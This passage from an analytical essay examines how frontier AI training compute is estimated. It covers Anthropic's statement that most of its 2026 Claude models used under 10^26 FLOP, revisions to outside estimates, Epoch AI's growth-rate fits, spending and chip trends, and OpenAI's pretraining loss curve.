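Charts of the record have the same weakness as written claims about it. For each month, Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the logarithm of the highest Epoch AI compute estimate among all models published up to then. On the estimates above, the line would reach 26.7 with Grok 4 in July 2025, stay flat for over a year and step up to 26.97 with Astra.

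A running maximum leaves out models with no estimate, so the flat stretch after Grok 4 doesn't show that companies had stopped training larger ones. A high estimate also stays on the line until Epoch AI revises it or a later model exceeds it. If the figures for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are too high, for example because xAI trained in sixteen-bit at ordinary utilisation, they would have hidden any smaller records set in the meantime. Poleg warns that recent and undisclosed estimates are uncertain and can change, but the chart's last year of data could not support its summary that frontier compute "continues to grow exponentially".

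### Who is in the top seven

According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. These companies have a great many chips, but outsiders also had information on which to base estimates for all four. Meta published parameter counts and data sizes for its largest models, xAI trained in one well-documented building that Musk discussed publicly, and OpenAI disclosed Astra's chip count. Epoch AI had some details of Google's hardware for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

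Anthropic's absence from the top seven is odd, because in mid-2025 Claude Opus 4 ranked second on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, behind Grok 3, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding Grok 4 and Astra would move it down to fourth. To fall out of the top seven, it must have been passed by at least four more models from other companies since then, or Epoch AI must have lowered or withdrawn its estimate.

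The second explanation fits the description well. Removing Anthropic's models from the 2025 list and adding Grok 4 and Astra gives a top six of Astra, Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B tied for seventh at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. All eight come from the four companies that Our World in Data names. This doesn't prove that the current list is the same, since newer models may have displaced some of the older ones.

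If it does, the top seven reflect whose compute can be estimated at least as much as who trains the largest models. Google's place would rest on a model from 2023, and seventh place would require so little compute that Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models wouldn't exclude them. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would fit the statement's "under 10^26" and still rank fourth. If newer models have instead raised the compute needed for seventh place above 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are missing from the top seven because they were too small.

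## Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. They added that outsiders' estimates are usually too high. Leading developers rarely release information that outsiders can check their estimates against, so even this imprecise statement is useful.

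### Who wrote what

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the statement in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a long post about how AI companies might limit their own pace. He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish made much the same points on X at about the same time, so news reports differ on who made the statement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits Kaplan, while IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) credits McCandlish. The fullest account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), distinguishes the two posts.

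Kaplan's post is mostly about pretraining, but its 10^26 figure also includes the later training stages. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) reports that McCandlish confirmed this on X. The comment also quotes Kaplan's post as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less".

Kaplan argued that better methods now matter so much that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data.

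### What "most" leaves open

Neither man named a model, gave a total or said how much the largest run used. The figures are left-censored, but the bound applies to most of the group and not to any particular model, so Epoch AI could not enter "under 10^26" for any model in its database on this evidence. The statement implies that the median Claude model of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, but it sets no upper limit on the largest, which is the one that matters for the compute record.

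It helps to count the models. Willison (2026) reproduces data on what companies spent on each Claude model in July, and 机器之心 names the later releases. Together they give at least thirteen models for 2026:

- Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5
- Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5
- Haiku 5.5
- Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 (counting each numbered Mythos model together with the Fable model of the same number)

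"Most" of thirteen is seven. Mythos and Fable are the most expensive line, and all four of those entries could be over 10^26 FLOP without making the statement false. So could Opus 5.5 as well, which would still leave eight models under the line. This is roughly how Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of training runs on LessWrong, reads it. In his reply to backslashN he thinks that Mythos and Fable may well have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 used less. (Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, so the statement doesn't cover it directly.)

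The phrase about the frontier is slight evidence for the opposite view. McCandlish wrote of "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so at least two such models must be under 10^26 FLOP. Opus 5.5 is an obvious candidate, since 机器之心 reports that it scored 177.4 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities in September, against 174.6 for Fable 5.1 a month earlier. If Opus 5.5 and the whole Mythos and Fable line were over the threshold, the frontier models under it would have to be earlier or cheaper ones, such as Opus 4.6. That is possible if Anthropic means the best model on general sale at the time, but this is a slightly loose reading of the phrase.

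Prices also suggest that the Mythos line is bigger. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for Mythos 5 as for Opus 4.8. If that means Mythos 5 has twice as many active parameters, and if Anthropic increased the training data in the same proportion, Mythos 5 took about four times as much compute. It would then be under 10^26 FLOP only if Opus 4.8 took less than 2.5 × 10^25. In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, a thread he began in 2024, Nesov guesses that Fable 5 has 10 to 20 trillion parameters in total, though only the active ones count towards compute. This evidence isn't conclusive, because prices depend on what customers will pay as well as on size. Perhaps the best evidence that some model exceeded 10^26 FLOP is that Anthropic wrote "most". If every Claude model of 2026 had been under that figure, "all" would have been more impressive, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to avoid it.

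The statement also gives an incomplete picture of the compute record because it covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased ones, from August, September and November. The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, and nobody outside the company knows its compute.

It is also unclear what Anthropic counts. If it converts eight-bit operations into sixteen-bit ones, its totals could be half of Epoch AI's. Nesov also suspects that Opus 4.8 was trained partly using Mythos 5, a larger "teacher" model. If so, Opus 4.8's total would exceed 10^26 FLOP if Mythos 5's did and the teacher's training should be included. Epoch AI leaves open whether it should.

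### How Nesov revised his estimate

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He started from the hardware. He supposed that Anthropic had used the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips for three months in late 2024, at 40% utilisation and in eight-bit arithmetic:

50,000 chips × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov assumed eight-bit arithmetic, which doubled his result. He chose it because Nvidia designed its next chip, Rubin, to run eight-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as sixteen-bit ones, compared with twice as fast on earlier chips. He took this as a sign that the industry was moving to eight-bit training.

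From the compute he worked out the size of the model. Published experiments suggested to him that a mixture of experts of this kind learns most efficiently from about 120 tokens per active parameter. Putting that into the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token gives

6 × 120 × (650 billion)² ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP,

so the model would have about 650 billion active parameters.

Finally, Nesov checked his estimate against prices. A model of that size needs 1.3 trillion operations to process one input token. On Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, at 60% utilisation and $1.23 per chip-hour, processing a million input tokens would cost Anthropic about $0.57, for which it charges $5. After adding the cost of generating output, he calculated a gross margin of 83–84% for Opus 4.8. SemiAnalysis had put the margin at over 80%, which seemed to support his estimate.

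Given McCandlish's post, the 2026 Opus models are unlikely to have used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in total. In his reply, Nesov considers what would have to change if pretraining had used a quarter of the compute he had assumed.

| Assumption | Earlier guess | After 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format in training | Eight-bit | Sixteen-bit |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
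| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Pretraining compute these imply | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The fourfold cut comes entirely from halving the number of chips and halving the operations each chip performs per second, so he now thinks his estimate of chip-time was only double what it should have been.

The most instructive change is to serving utilisation. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so Nesov's old efficiency assumptions would now give a higher margin. He offsets this by assuming that Anthropic's chips work less efficiently than he had thought. At 450 billion parameters and 40% utilisation, reading a million tokens costs about $0.59, almost exactly the old figure. Both versions therefore fit the price about equally well, although one assumes a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the other 7 × 10^25.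 The agreement with SemiAnalysis, which had looked like confirmation, was not evidence for one over the other.

The disclosure doesn't establish the new figures either. It requires Nesov's first pretraining estimate to be cut by a factor of somewhat more than three, because post-training has to fit under the threshold too, and he cut it by a factor of four. His revised figure leaves room for post-training that used up to 37% as much compute as pretraining. If Anthropic used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, then pretraining took less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and his first estimate was more than six times too high. He could also have lowered the estimate by keeping the assumption of eight-bit arithmetic and reducing the number of chips to 12,500.

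The statement may not test Nesov's guess at all, because the guess was about the pretraining run behind the original Opus 4, from May 2025, and the statement covers models from 2026. Nesov connects the two by supposing that Opus 4.8 still builds on that run. Other forum members disagree. Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which would be odd without a new pretraining run. Opus 4.5 was also faster than Opus 4 and cost a third as much, as one would expect of a smaller model. Nesov answers that developers can adapt a model to a new tokenizer, and that better hardware explains the speed and price. If the objectors are right, his figure for the original Opus 4 could still be correct, and so could Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

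Nesov has applied the same fourfold cut to runs that Anthropic's statement doesn't cover. He had estimated that the largest pretraining runs behind 2026 models used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and thought Mythos 5 was probably one of them. He now assumes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, and has lowered his figure for the model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27. The cut changes who holds the compute record. Mythos 5 would have used more than GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and months earlier, under the old estimate, but the new figure for Fable 5 is about a third of Astra's.

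This is partly reasonable. If Anthropic used sixteen-bit arithmetic, it probably used it for its bigger models too, which accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two comes from the number of chips in one run, and a smaller Opus run is only weak evidence that the Mythos run was smaller too.

### Filling the blanks from a trend

An analyst could have estimated the missing compute figures for Anthropic's 2026 models by starting from an older Claude model's compute and assuming growth at a steady rate. The table shows the estimate this method gives for a model released in July 2026.

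| Starting point | At threefold growth a year | At fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (3.4 × 10^25 FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (1.5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 5.4 × 10^26 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

All of these figures are too high for most of the models whose missing estimates they would have replaced, by a factor of at least 1.6 and perhaps well over ten. An analyst extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had to assume that training compute grew less than 2.1-fold a year to stay under 10^26 FLOP.

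The comparison slightly understates the trend's accuracy, because the trend starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model when it came out, while "most" of the 2026 models includes cheap ones such as Haiku 5.5. The trend may be accurate for the largest run. Fivefold growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, very close to Nesov's new figure for Fable 5. Using the trend value for every missing figure would still have overestimated most models, because a company releases many models for each one at the top of its range.

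Anthropic's compute spending would have been an even poorer guide. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the money goes to other things, such as serving users and running experiments. But at the same rates, a tenth of that quarter's spending would pay for a run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic could have afforded a much larger model than the ones it described.

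### Were outside estimates usually too high?

Kaplan didn't name the estimates he had in mind, so the word "typically" is hard to check. In at least one clear earlier case, in early 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP class model, and Anthropic then told him that it wasn't (Willison, 2025). If Epoch AI's entry of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP is right, Mollick's figure was about three times too high.

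Errors of a factor of three or four are not large for this field, and would fall within the factor of ten that Epoch AI allows for a "likely" estimate. But both errors are in the same direction, so averaging outsiders' guesses wouldn't remove them. However, Nesov and Mollick are only two cases, and both corrections came from Anthropic. A company has more reason to correct a guess that makes its methods look wasteful than one that makes them look efficient, so corrections are a biased sample of errors.

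Anthropic's own hints about model size were no more reliable. It also told Mollick that "future models will be much bigger". A forecaster who took this at face value would have wrongly expected most Claude models to exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The remark may still have been true of Mythos and Fable.

The disclosure worried people who plan international agreements to limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because a project that needs less compute is easier to hide. backslashN called it "really bad news". Nesov was less sure, since the most dangerous capabilities may still need larger runs. Barnett (2025) had concluded, from a catalogue of 36 innovations in pretraining, that caps on compute alone would probably do little to slow the development of better methods.

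### Anthropic's interests and its rivals

Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency, and its statement about compute also supports its policy proposals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering it to 10^25 for large developers, and the best argument for that change is that capable models have been trained with less than 10^26.

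On the other hand, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and he admits that publishing the figure puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. A false statement would also be risky, because the EU's AI Office can demand the exact totals. The statement is therefore probably true as worded. Anthropic's interest is more likely to have influenced the wording, since the company chose to describe most of its models and leave out the biggest.

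Cutting the estimates for every other company's models by the same factor would be a mistake. If Anthropic is more efficient than its rivals, guesses based on capability will be too high for Anthropic in particular. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra also has firmer support than Nesov's guess had, because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many chips it used. A quarter of that estimate would be about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 of those chips could complete in four weeks at 40% utilisation. That would be strangely short for a flagship run.

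## The estimate that frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year

Anyone who fills in missing compute figures from a trend has to choose a growth rate, and the usual choice is four- to fivefold a year. This rate comes from a 2024 article in which Epoch AI recommended it as a summary of recent growth and a baseline for forecasts. The article's fits range from about threefold to almost elevenfold a year, depending on the models and years included.

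The table gives the main ones and adds two later figures from Epoch AI. One is a newer fit on its page about growth since 2010, and the other comes from its summary of its findings.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5–11.8x |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
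| Top ten by compute at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |
| Notable models, newer fit | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7x | 4.3–5.2x |
| Frontier language models, later summary | Since 2020 | 5x | 4–6x |

The rate fitted to notable models describes a typical notable model, and most of these are far smaller than the leaders, while the rate fitted to the top ten describes the frontier as measured by compute. The two rates can differ for years, as they did for language models, which started small and grew ninefold a year until the largest of them caught up with the rest of AI around 2020.

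Our World in Data uses Epoch AI's database, so it doesn't provide an independent check. It says compute has doubled roughly every six months since about 2010, which is roughly fourfold growth a year, and Human Progress reposted that text. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also gives 4.1x a year since 2010, the same as the 2024 fit.

### Choosing the "frontier" models

Epoch AI has changed its definition of a frontier model. In 2022 it counted models with compute well above the average of their time (0.76 standard deviations, on a logarithmic scale, within a two-year window). By 2024 it preferred models in the top ten by compute when they came out. On the same data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7x a year and the new one 5.3x. A later Epoch AI analysis of training times uses the top five.

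The growth estimate hardly depends on how many models the list includes. Epoch AI tried every length from five to twenty and got growth estimates between 5.2x and 5.4x. In a separate analysis of what drives the growth, Epoch AI found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. But every version of the list draws on the same recorded models, so these comparisons can't show how a missing model would affect the estimate.

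A model without a compute figure is left out of the fit, and it also doesn't raise the threshold that later models must pass to count as frontier. That threshold is now low. With GPT-6 Astra added to Epoch AI's table of notable models, fifth place belongs to the preview of Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a new model with a recorded 6 × 10^25 FLOP would count as frontier. Suppose Google and OpenAI had trained six models in 2026 with 3 × 10^26 FLOP each and disclosed nothing. The true threshold would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the new model's compute, but the new model would still enter the fit as one of the year's largest runs and pull the trend line down.

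Missing figures can also make the frontier trend too steep. If Anthropic published a total of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for one of its 2026 models, that model would enter the top five and lower the recent end of the trend line.

The top-five rule has another weakness, which would remain even if every figure were public. A model enters the fit only if it is larger than the current fifth-place model, so a year in which nobody trains one that large adds no points. In Epoch AI's table, only four models from 2025 make the top five at release (Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Behemoth and Grok 4), and none does after July. A line through the earlier points would keep its old slope, as it does in the invented example where the largest runs stop growing.

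A few bad estimates can have a large effect on a trend based on a short list of models. Including two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowered Epoch AI's estimate of frontier growth after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Epoch AI left them out as atypical because most of their compute went into simulating games. Its newer table lists them at 3.4 and 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, well below Google's 2016 translation system GNMT, so the earlier estimates were apparently far too high.

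### How little recent data the fits contain

Epoch AI's growth rate for notable models has barely moved. It was 4.4x in 2022, with 98 compute estimates, 4.1x in 2024, with 333, and 4.7x in the newer fit, with 428. (The page with the newer fit still has 4.4x in its opening sentence, as did Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* in September 2025. The page doesn't explain the difference.)

That stability is weak evidence that growth has continued, because very little of the data is recent. Epoch AI removes models with no compute figure before fitting the line. The remaining table has 54 models from 2024, 22 from 2025 and none from 2026. It ends with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and lacks GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were all released earlier.

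A long fit would also react slowly if the data were complete. Suppose that compute grew steadily and then stopped growing for the last part of the period, a fraction f of the whole. With data spread evenly over time, the fitted slope (in logarithms) falls by a share of

3f² − 2f³.

If the training compute of notable models grew 4.5x a year from 2010 to the end of 2024 and then stayed flat for two years, f would be 2/17 and the fit would still give 4.2x a year. That drop is smaller than the width of the estimate's error range. A fit that starts in 2020 is more sensitive and would fall from 5x to 3.6x. Either drop would appear only if the models from those two years had compute figures.

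The changing mix of models affects the median compute in Epoch AI's table more than growth does. The median was 7 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023, 3.2 × 10^24 in 2024 and 4 × 10^24 in 2025, a 44-fold jump followed by a rise of about a quarter. Developers can't have scaled up a typical run that much between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 entries include many small models for biology, speech and images, while the 2024 entries are mostly large language models.

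The newer table also has different figures for two of the largest runs. It lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over three times the estimate on the mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP and almost exactly what the model's hardware implies. It lists Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter lower than on the mid-2025 list. The recent end of the trend therefore depends on a handful of estimates that can still change a lot.

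In 2024, Epoch AI also checked its growth rate more simply, by extrapolating from GPT-3 in May 2020 to the largest models of 2023. Both models fell between the lines for fourfold and fivefold yearly growth or close to them. The table repeats the check from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and extends it to later records.

| Model | Release | At 4x a year (FLOP) | At 5x a year (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
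| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 9.4 × 10^26 |

The four- to fivefold range fit well for five years, but Astra falls below it, at half the compute of the fourfold line and an eighth of the fivefold line. Average growth from GPT-3 to Astra is 3.6x a year. The frontier would be back on the fourfold line if Astra's compute were twice the estimate, or if an unrecorded run had used about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Such a run would have needed the equivalent of 600,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation. At least two single sites had that many by the end of May 2026, so fourfold growth could have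 continued without being recorded. A run on the fivefold line would have needed the equivalent of 2.4 million H100s, or 1.2 million using eight-bit arithmetic. The largest site had about 760,000, so fivefold growth almost certainly did not continue.

### Spending, chips and data centres

Some series on the growth of AI computing don't depend on a figure for each model, so developers' silence about training runs affects them much less.

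| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | To 2026 | 3x |
| OpenAI's chips, in H100-equivalents | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1x |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x |

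The spending figures are from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the supercomputer rate is from an earlier Epoch AI newsletter. The sales figure, from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, is much lower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) add in *The Epoch Brief* that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that the change isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips.

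The figures for OpenAI's computing capacity, electric power and spending are consistent with each other. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. It based these estimates on OpenAI's own figures for electric power. Power only tripled each year, but capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Newer chips also do more work per dollar, an improvement that Epoch AI puts at 1.35x a year. Spending grew threefold a year, and multiplying that by 1.35 gives about the same fourfold growth in capacity.

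None of this measures the largest training run, though. In 2025 only about half of OpenAI's compute went to research, including experiments. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic's costs for 2025 totaled about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training models. A company with rapidly growing sales can increase its spending on compute fourfold without training anything larger than it did the year before.

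Differences in accounting make the two companies harder to compare. Both sell access to their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, while OpenAI, at least until 2026, did not. Some of Anthropic's faster growth may therefore come from cloud sales, which OpenAI's figures leave out. Developers could make such comparisons easier by publishing how they divide their compute, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

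The number of chips a company has is a poor guide to who trains the largest models. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had the most chips at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind (1.58 million), Anthropic (1.19 million), Meta's AI lab (1 million) and SpaceXAI (615,000). SpaceXAI's Grok 4 held the compute record at that time, even though the company had the fewest chips of the five.

OpenAI's largest training run has grown more slowly than its fleet of chips. The fleet grew 4.5-fold during 2025, while the estimated compute of the largest run took 19 months to grow by the same factor, from GPT-4.5 to Astra. Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is only about 4% of what OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year at 40% utilisation, so the fleet's total capacity sets a very loose upper limit on the compute of one run.

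Global chip sales are even further removed from the compute used in frontier training runs. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading developers' compute could grow faster than the total for some time if they take a larger share. But if sales keep growing 2.5x a year, fourfold annual growth in the largest runs will need an ever larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever.

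Of these series, the capacity of the largest single site is probably the closest to what a forecaster wants, because many developers still train on one site. But OpenAI trained Astra, the biggest recorded run of the year, on a site with little more than a third of the capacity of the largest. In Epoch AI's data, that Texas site had the equivalent of 250,000 H100s from December 2025 to at least late March 2026, which matches the 100,000 newer chips OpenAI mentioned. The largest site in March, which Anthropic uses, had the equivalent of 690,000.

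A longer run also uses more compute on the same chips. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Combined with yearly growth of 2.5x for leading supercomputers or 3.3x for the largest site, that gives 3.5x or 4.6x. Hardware could therefore have supported roughly four- to fivefold growth a year. But only 38 models in the analysis had a known training time. Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because better chips and methods become available during the run. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training times stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold growth would fall to 3.6x and fourfold growth to 2.9x. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

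### A forecast that depends on the trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. It calls this length, given in human working time, the "time horizon". From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect this trend.

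In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. Better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute and the time horizon have both grown at constant rates, the two rates must be proportional:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth,

with all growth measured in logarithms. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because it slows both the scaling of models and the search for better methods.

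Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

A lower estimate of recent compute growth changes the forecast in one of two ways. The table shows how long the time horizon takes to double and to grow tenfold when different rates are used in the formula.

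| Past compute growth | Future compute growth | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | 4.5x | 7 months | 23 months |
| 4.5x | 3.3x | 8.8 months | 29 months |
| 4.5x | 2.5x | 11.5 months | 38 months |
| 3.3x | 3.3x | 7 months | 23 months |
| 3.3x | 2.5x | 9.1 months | 30 months |

If compute grew 4.5x a year in the past and has now slowed to 3.3x, progress slows too. If it has grown only 3.3x a year all along and still does, the forecast doesn't change, because less compute produced the same progress. If a forecaster takes future growth from an outside source, such as 2.5x from chip sales, a lower figure for past growth shortens the forecast for a tenfold increase from 38 months to 30. A gap in the database can therefore move the forecast in either direction or not at all, depending on whether the missing figures would show a slowdown or a rate that was always lower.

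The rate of 3.3x a year has an empirical basis. Whitfill and colleagues measured compute by OpenAI's research spending, converted to FLOP, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3x a year, which is noticeably slower than the four- to fivefold growth they cite for training compute.

Their model rests on some strong assumptions. They tested it by comparing AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. One common slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, but the line flattened for the largest models, and the test covered only two families. The model also treats compute as the only bottleneck in finding better methods. If researchers' work matters too, a slowdown in compute alone would slow progress less, and AI systems that do much of the research themselves could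 completely break the link between compute growth and progress.

Bogaart and colleagues report that scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities have risen faster since late 2024, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was above even that faster trend in November 2026. The compute record has risen only slowly since Grok 3, but this need not contradict the model, because its input is all compute for research, including experiments. OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled in 2025 alone. For this forecast, a flat compute record would therefore be a poor reason to expect slower progress.

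## OpenAI's loss curve and the split between compute and better methods

Capabilities have been improving faster while the compute record has moved slowly. This could mean that better methods have replaced larger training runs as the main cause of progress, but testing that requires compute figures for the newest leading models, and most of those figures are missing.

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a chart of how well their models predict text after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models on this measure and base shared safety standards on it. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to pass an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The charts go back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 and contain internal data of a kind both companies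 rarely release, but they plot the measure against time, not compute.

### What pretraining loss measures

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To work out its loss on a text, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

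loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the token that came next),

where N is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11. Lower is better. Another name for the loss is log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

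The test is fair only on text the model has not seen in training, so OpenAI used a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models since GPT-3.5, leaving out a newer internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. On the fitted lines, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three to four years before it.

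The ratio is less certain than the break itself. The first slope is so close to zero that small changes to it change the ratio a lot. A slope of 0.030 would make the ratio 5, and 0.016 would make it almost 10. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

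Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.50 and a new tokenizer needs 4% fewer tokens for the same code. An equally good model using the new tokenizer would have a loss of 0.52. That apparent setback of 0.02 would cancel almost a year of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change would therefore make the curve look too flat before 2026, but it would not explain the steep fall afterwards.

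Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. A change in training data could also matter, because a developer that puts more code into pretraining will get a lower loss on code even if the model has not improved much at anything else.

### Larger runs or better methods

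Over a modest range, loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of "effective compute" rises. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a developer can double it with a run twice as large or with methods that need half the compute. The yearly fall in loss is then

fall in loss = b × (ln of yearly compute growth + ln of yearly efficiency growth),

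where b is a constant. The charts contain only the left-hand side. Knowing b as well would give the sum of the two terms, but dividing that sum requires a compute figure for each model.

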